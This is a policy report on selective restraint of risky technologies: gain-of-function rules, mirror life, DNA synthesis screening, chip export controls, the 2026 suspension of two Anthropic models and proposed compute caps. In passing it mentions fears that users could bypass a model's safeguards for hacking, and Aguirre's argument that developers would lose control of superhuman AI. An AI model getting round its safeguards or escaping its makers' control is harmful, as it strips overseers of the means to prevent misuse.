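The definition of gain of function caused problems from the start. In 2016 NIH agreed that the pause did not cover the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance's work on altered bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. As a condition, the researchers had to report any virus that grew much better than the original. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly a result in which infected mice became sicker than expected. EcoHealth disputed this. Whether or not it broke the condition, the episode shows how much oversight depends on researchers reporting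 their own results.

A stricter policy written in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), officials had 120 days to produce a replacement policy. Reason (2025) reported that they missed that deadline. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

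The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces lists of named pathogens with a definition based on risk. Research counts as dangerous gain of function if it meets both of these tests:

- It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines, or recreating an extinct one.
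- It could result in serious harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment.

Federal agencies may not fund such research. They may fund work that could lead to it, but only after an independent review body recommends the project. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal money for life sciences for up to five years. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country or organisation on a list of concern.

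The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, has long wanted tighter limits and welcomes the new policy. He writes that it prohibits research in all seven categories, including experiments like those that adapted bird flu to ferrets. His summary leaves out the second test, which is whether the research could cause serious harm. Changing which animals a virus can infect falls into one of the seven categories, but researchers do this routinely to study human diseases in mice, and much of that work could not cause serious harm. How much the policy forbids will depend on how reviewers apply the second test.

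The projects flagged under the executive order had not begun to resume by the end of the year. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps them paused until the new arrangements are ready. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, although another passage of the policy gives departments until mid-January for their guidance. They do not appear to have announced either by early December. The suspension has lasted about nineteen months, largely because officials were slow to write the rules for ending it.

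The United States has stopped funding most of this work, including what it used to fund abroad, but the work has not ended. Other countries can continue it, and companies without federal funding face no prohibition. The government encourages those companies to adopt similar oversight, and officials say they will explore laws on private research.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA with right-handed sugars. In theory, a "mirror bacterium" made only of the opposite forms would work much as an ordinary one does. But immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria depend on the shape of their targets, so they might not work against it. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural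 enemies. It could use fewer nutrients than an ordinary microbe, but it could live on those that have no handedness.

Nobody has made a mirror organism, but until recently public bodies paid for work towards one. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, adds that the foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 for work on synthetic mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders supported related projects.

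In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the dangers were not extraordinary. In a passage quoted by GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetic engineering, they also asked funders not to support attempts to create them.

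Researchers have since scaled back or abandoned the earlier projects, and several American funders have said they will not fund the creation of mirror life. The British research funder UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. The US National Academies held a workshop and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to agree on limits. In July 2026 the United States went furthest among governments by including mirror organisms in its ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research.

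However, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an article by Singapore scientists in The Straits Times, points out that there is no binding worldwide ban and that most of these limits do not cover private money. The warning's co-authors told Ireland that they did not think anyone was now trying to make mirror bacteria. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, and that others might try because they doubt the danger or expect to control it.

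The hardest disagreement is about where research towards mirror life should stop. Individual mirror molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. A mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would build mirror proteins, could make such molecules more cheaply, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Some scientists think nobody should build a mirror ribosome. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would prefer not to see one but could accept it if nobody then put it into a cell. He is disappointed that scientific bodies have not at least agreed on a moratorium on research aimed directly at creating mirror life.

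The evidence of danger is also incomplete. Computer simulations by Fady's centre suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the bacteria would escape the immune system. Some sugars that immune systems recognise vary in form across species. Researchers can test parts of this question with mirror molecules alone, and Fady wants them to do so soon. But nobody can confirm how a mirror bacterium would spread unless someone makes one.

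Most estimates put mirror life at least a decade away, and Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years. So scientists have so far given up a distant goal, which is easier than giving up a finished product. The World Health Organization sees few benefits in mirror life beyond scientific curiosity. Its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that chemical synthesis could probably supply enough mirror molecules for medicine. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States commit to not making mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying. That advice makes sense if an escaped organism would harm its makers as much as their enemies.

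### What made restraint easier

The five cases had some favourable conditions in common, though not to the same extent.

| Research | Small expert community | Dependence on public money | Moral or safety concern | Little short-term profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes in 1974, no by 1980 | High at first | Divided | No |
| Reproductive cloning | Fairly small | Partial | Strong and lasting | Yes |
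| Heritable editing | No longer | Low for clinical use | Strong, but may weaken | Yes, so far |
| Gain of function | Fairly small | High | Fear of accidents | Yes |
| Mirror life | Yes | High | Mostly among experts | Yes |

In 1974 Berg's committee could reach nearly everyone able to do the experiments. That is still close to true for mirror life, since many of the field's leaders signed the warning. CRISPR is now too widely used for any committee to have that influence over embryo editing, and the UN board expects the cost of making mirror life to fall, which would let more people try. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living parts that copied its genome and divided for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, but the same skills would help somebody build one. The Singapore scientists also cite Amodei's argument that an AI model more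 powerful than any today could considerably shorten the time needed.

Governments can stop publicly funded research simply by refusing to pay for it. This control over funding has been the main tool of American policy since the NIH guidelines of 1976, but it works less well as private funding grows. Under the July 2026 policy, a university that receives federal money must report dangerous work even when others pay for it, but a privately funded start-up with no federal grants need not. Only a law that applied to everyone, regardless of funding, would close that gap.

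Moral feeling has sustained the ban on cloning for decades, but it can change once a technique works. Many people objected to in vitro fertilisation before Louise Brown, the first baby conceived that way, was born in 1978, but it soon became an ordinary treatment. Healthy gene-edited children might change opinion in the same way. Mirror life arouses less instinctive disgust, so restraint depends more on people believing the experts. New evidence about the danger could strengthen or weaken that restraint.

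The profit motive was strongest in recombinant DNA, where the pause was shortest and rules soon replaced it. But low profit is not enough to make restraint last. Gain-of-function research brings its sponsors little profit, yet its first pause ended after three years, partly because governments and virologists thought the work would help them prepare for pandemics. Heritable editing could soon be a harder test of restraint, because fertility clinics already have the customers and the equipment to implant an embryo. If a company could offer clinics an edit that parents trusted, the existing bans would have to withstand a demand that human cloning never had.

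## Which parts of AI and biotechnology could be held back

Few people propose stopping AI or biotechnology altogether. The main reply to the claim that their spread is inevitable is selective restraint, which means holding back particular capabilities, uses or actors while the rest of a technology goes ahead. Someone can accept that AI will spread through offices and gene editing will stay a routine laboratory tool, and still think governments could prevent anyone from making mirror bacteria or limit who trains the largest AI models.

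This position makes the inevitability claim harder to defend, because the fourth premise, that nobody can offset rivalry, open research and profit, would have to be true of each dangerous capability separately.

### Drivers that work against one another

State rivalry, open research and profit sometimes conflict. Open research spreads knowledge that states and companies often want to keep from their rivals. OpenAI, for example, does not disclose its training methods, and China has drafted export rules for model weights. Rivalry can also conflict with profit. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China because the two countries are rivals. These restrictions cost American chipmakers money, and smugglers evade them for profit.

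Secrecy slows the spread of a technology but not its development. A company that guards its model weights may also be spending billions on the next model to stay ahead. The likely result is a few leading developers who advance quickly. Secrecy helps with dangers that grow with the number of people able to cause them, such as engineered pathogens. It does little about dangers that arise inside a leading company, such as losing control of an AI system, and may make them harder for outsiders to notice in time.

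### Five tests

The history of weapons and biological research suggests five conditions that make a capability easier to hold back:

- A key input has few suppliers, like enriched uranium.
- Outsiders can see the activity. Scientists traced illegal production of a CFC to eastern China by measuring the air.
- Few actors are capable of it. In 1974 Paul Berg's committee could reach nearly everyone who was able to do the riskiest DNA experiments.
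- Substitutes provide most of the benefit, as other gases did in refrigerators.
- The harm also falls on the user, so even a selfish actor has a reason to stop.

| Capability | Few suppliers of a key input | Visible to outsiders | Few capable actors | Substitutes | Harm falls on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Yes, advanced chips | Data centres are visible, but their work is not | Yes | Partly: smaller or specialised models | Yes if the developer loses control, no if others misuse the model |
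| Using open weights already released | No | No | No | Partly: models on a company's servers | Rarely |
| Ordering dangerous DNA by mail | Partly: a few large suppliers and many small ones | Yes, to the supplier | No for ordering, fewer for using the DNA | Yes: most research can use other sequences | Only if the pathogen spreads back |
| Making dangerous DNA on a benchtop machine | Partly: few makers, but many machines already sold | No, unless the machine checks the sequence | No for running the machine, fewer for using the DNA | Yes: screened mail order | Only if the pathogen spreads back |
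| Making a mirror organism | Uncertain | Poorly | Yes, for now | Yes: chemically made mirror molecules | Yes |

These entries are judgements, and nobody has shown that the number of favourable answers predicts whether a technology can be held back. The tests also leave out how much people want the capability. Frontier training does well on the first and third tests, but its rewards are enormous. Mirror organisms are the best candidate for restraint because there are few capable actors, the danger is shared and there is little immediate profit.

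Open weights already in circulation are the hardest part to hold back, so a government that wanted to restrict a model would have to act before its release. Even after release, someone who downloads a very large model needs hardware to run it. The 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte each, which is about the combined memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. A criminal could rent that much hardware, but the rental company could ask who the customer was.

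### Export controls on chips

The supply of advanced chips can be restricted because very few companies are able to make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to ship these machines to China, so Chinese chipmakers have had to use older equipment.

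The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, it tightened the rules a year later, partly to stop Nvidia from selling chips designed to fall just below the limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips, called H800s.

Nobody has measured how much export controls on chips delayed Chinese AI, because nobody knows what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips. Some evidence suggests the controls did cause a delay. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on chips, not a shortage of money. Chinese companies also have far less computing power than their American competitors, but their models trail by only months, partly because of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The controls have probably limited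 Chinese companies' computing power more than the quality of their best models.

Chinese companies have also got around the controls, so their record is weak evidence of what strict enforcement would achieve. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, including servers with Nvidia chips. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries instead of importing them. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it and did not replace it for eighteen months. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reached data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

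American policy loosened and tightened in the same year. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had presumed it would refuse to license certain chips for China. Its January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The rule covers chips, such as the H200, with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. Reuters cites licensing data from a congressional committee showing that officials approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though not all of these were necessarily delivered.

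In May the bureau confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries need licences wherever they operate (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). On 16 November the government also restricted remote access. A data centre outside the United States now needs American permission to receive certain chips if it provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing (threshold from Barik, *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy*). That equals about 760 H200s, well under half the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences for advanced chips, because American officials think their companies are more likely to pass them on.

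The Commerce Department, which will enforce the November rule, had resisted it, while the Treasury and State secretaries pushed for it, according to ANI's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations*. A chokepoint is useful only if a government wants to use it, and for much of 2025 and 2026 the American government was divided over whether to do so. Better tracking might help. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but the company opposes a bill that would make location checks compulsory.

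### Screening DNA orders

Many of the largest suppliers of synthetic DNA voluntarily screen their orders and customers, but others do not. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that one lax supplier can make the others' screening ineffective.

Voluntary screening of orders by suppliers has done badly in tests. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The sales were legal and the researchers had no harmful purpose, but the suppliers had not established that through careful checks.

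Screening software can also become outdated. In October 2025, a study in *Science* showed in computer tests that the software could miss some proteins redesigned by AI. The study did not show that these proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies fixed the flaw before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, which argues that someone must keep paying for such repairs. One possible solution is to judge a sequence by what it does as well as by what it resembles. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote that an American standard would require this from 13 October, but that by 2 October the government had still not issued the promised guidance.

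On 5 November 2026 the United States made the screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal research funding for the first time. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a report in *Science* on the policy. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen their orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, the last in October 2027.

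Scientists quoted in the report welcomed the policy but described several gaps:

- It covers only researchers with federal funding, and only in the United States.
- It requires screening only of sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the paired letters of DNA. Esvelt fears that someone could divide an order among suppliers to stay below that length.
- It applies to new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back older ones, but nobody has to return one.
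- The standards institute NIST must make the system work, and it may not get enough money to do so.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that people can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. Screening DNA orders therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

A law could extend the screening duty to everyone in the country. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress already has a suitable text. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have proposed one bill, and two members of the House have proposed a narrower one. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June asking for mandatory screening. The rule would fall on another industry, so they give up little by supporting it, but their support also means that screening has few powerful opponents.

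American law would still not bind foreign suppliers, and about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could partly substitute for a treaty. A foreign company that wants American customers would have to screen their orders, and might find it simplest to screen everyone's. That should work for companies that export, but not for those that sell only in their own country.

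*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The paper also calls for enough secrecy about the results that an attacker cannot tell which suppliers are careless. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would then fail nine times out of ten. Openness usually helps outsiders to check a safety system, but publishing these results would let attackers go straight to the remaining tenth.

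### Withdrawing AI that people already use

Governments have also given up particular AI systems after adopting them. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. Most helped officials make decisions about policing, welfare fraud or child protection. Thirty-one had already been in use. Officials had banned or placed moratoriums on 18 in advance, mostly facial recognition systems.

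Several reasons often contributed to the same decision:

| Reason for stopping | Number of the 61 systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical investigation by the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |

Redden and colleagues studied AI systems that government agencies had stopped using. In the Netherlands, for example, a court stopped SyRI, which combined personal records to look for benefit fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to privacy. The cases are good evidence that citizens and courts can reverse the use of AI, but weaker evidence that governments will give up systems they believe work, since half of the agencies doubted that theirs did. The researchers could not calculate how often governments give up such systems, because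 few governments publish lists of the ones they use. Bans can also be short-lived, as in New Orleans, which banned police use of facial recognition in 2020 and allowed it again in 2022.

Two much more powerful models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went offline in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national could use them. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

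The US government feared that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the technique the company had seen exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

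The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the bureau tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

Lawyers doubted that either power extended that far. A person who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer, but never obtains the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as releasing the technology. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau had advised three times since 2009 that remote access to software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over such access. The regulation also concerns particular countries,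 while the order applied to foreigners from every country. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Anthropic agreed to let federal officials test its frontier models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating ways around safeguards.

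The suspension showed that a government can stop the use of a frontier model worldwide within hours if the developer has kept the weights to itself. But it lasted only 18 days and did not remove the capability.

### What a delay would buy

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a form of selective restraint because it restricts the use of a new model for research to make later models more capable, but not its other uses. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives median estimates of how much time the limit would gain. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

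| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland expects a six-week delay to pretraining, like the one Anthropic announced, to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Most of the work continues during the delay because researchers can keep improving their methods.

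These numbers all come from the group's own model of how AI will speed up AI research. Nobody can check the model against experience, because no AI system has yet automated all of that research. Lifland also says the results vary widely around the medians. The estimates for the longer waiting period assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. He thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The finding that restricting the use of AI in research slows progress more than postponing one training run is probably more reliable than any single figure.

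Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, rather than a few months. Because that is far longer than the American lead over China, it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. This fallback covers the possibility that Amodei is right that a pause is infeasible.

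Delaying a capability can be worthwhile even if it will certainly spread in the end. Suppose a good defence against an engineered virus will be ready in ten years, and until then there is a 2% chance of disaster in each year that criminals can make the virus. If they can make it in three years, the world is exposed for seven years and the total risk is about 13%. If controls hold them back for another five years, the exposure lasts two years and the total risk is about 4%.

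The calculation assumes that work on defences continues during the delay. A pause that also stopped the research needed for the vaccine would have no benefit. If manufacturers kept making chips during a pause in AI training, developers could do much larger training runs once it ended and might quickly recover some of the lost time.

### A hard limit on computing power

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that society can get nearly all the benefits it wants from AI without building general-purpose systems that outperform people at almost everything. He thinks the makers of such systems would probably lose control of them. He therefore proposes indefinite caps on the total computation used to train a neural network and on how fast it may run. Governments would set the caps nationally and by treaty, and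 security features in the chips would help verify compliance.

Computation is convenient to limit because inspectors can count it and it needs physical chips. Aguirre suggested that the level used for GPT-4, about 10²⁵ operations, might mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. Companies have since gone well beyond that level, so a cap there would now forbid models already on sale. His historical evidence is also weaker than he implies. His examples of technologies that humanity has chosen not to pursue include human cloning, which few people wanted, and advanced biological weapons, which the Soviet Union developed in secret.

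The most serious technical objection is that algorithmic progress would weaken the cap. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of *r* each year, a cap of *C* must fall to *C/rᵗ* after *t* years to keep that result out of reach. The table starts with a cap of 10²⁶ operations and shows how many H200s, running for a year at 40% of their rated speed, would reach it.

| | Cap in operations | H200s needed for a year |
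|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | About 8,000 |
| After five years, threefold progress a year | 4 × 10²³ | About 33 |
| After five years, tenfold progress a year | 10²¹ | One, for about a month |

Inspectors can find a data centre with 8,000 chips, but they would struggle to find every group of 33, and could not find every individual chip without watching a great many ordinary businesses. One reply is that the cap would slow the progress that erodes it, since researchers discover and test many improvements through large experiments, and some improvements only help at large scale. Lifland's group prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would slow the discoveries directly. Both limits could last for years, though not for ever.

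### Surveillance, power and lost benefits

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers how far enforcement might have to go. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably prevent their citizens from committing rare but terrible crimes or solve global problems together, and among billions of people, a few would use a weapon of mass destruction whatever the consequences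 for themselves.

If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, safety might require extremely thorough policing and stronger global government. As an extreme example, he describes a tag that everyone would wear, with cameras and microphones, and software that would check the recordings for signs of forbidden work. He does not recommend building this system, and he recognises that a tyrant could use it. He also does not claim to know that there is a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

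Supporters of selective restraint can reply that the surveillance a control needs depends on where it is applied. Checking DNA orders affects a few hundred companies and their customers, and inspecting the largest data centres affects fewer still. Neither requires monitoring people in their homes. This reply becomes weaker as a capability gets cheaper and more sites need watching, which is a reason to prepare defences that will still work then while there are only a few sites to watch.

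Controls also give power to whoever runs them. The Fable letter was secret, came without warning and gave few reasons. Anthropic, which supports a government power to block unsafe models, objected that the decision should have followed a transparent process set out in law. Established companies may also shape the rules to keep out newcomers, a risk that Hopkins raises for DNA screening. Published thresholds, a right of appeal and independent inspectors would reduce these dangers. But leaving the technology uncontrolled can concentrate power too. Aguirre expects superhuman AI to give a few unaccountable companies vast economic and political power.

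Some of these restrictions would sacrifice far more benefits than others. Screening delays a small share of DNA orders, and a ban on mirror organisms would lose very little because chemists can supply almost all the same benefits in other ways. A long halt to frontier AI could do far more harm, because it might delay medical discoveries that would have helped many people. Germany's decision to close reactors similarly led to more deaths from air pollution. Aguirre answers that less powerful systems could deliver most of the medical discoveries. If he is right, his cap would sacrifice little, but nobody yet knows which cures, if any, would need an AI more capable than the cap allows.
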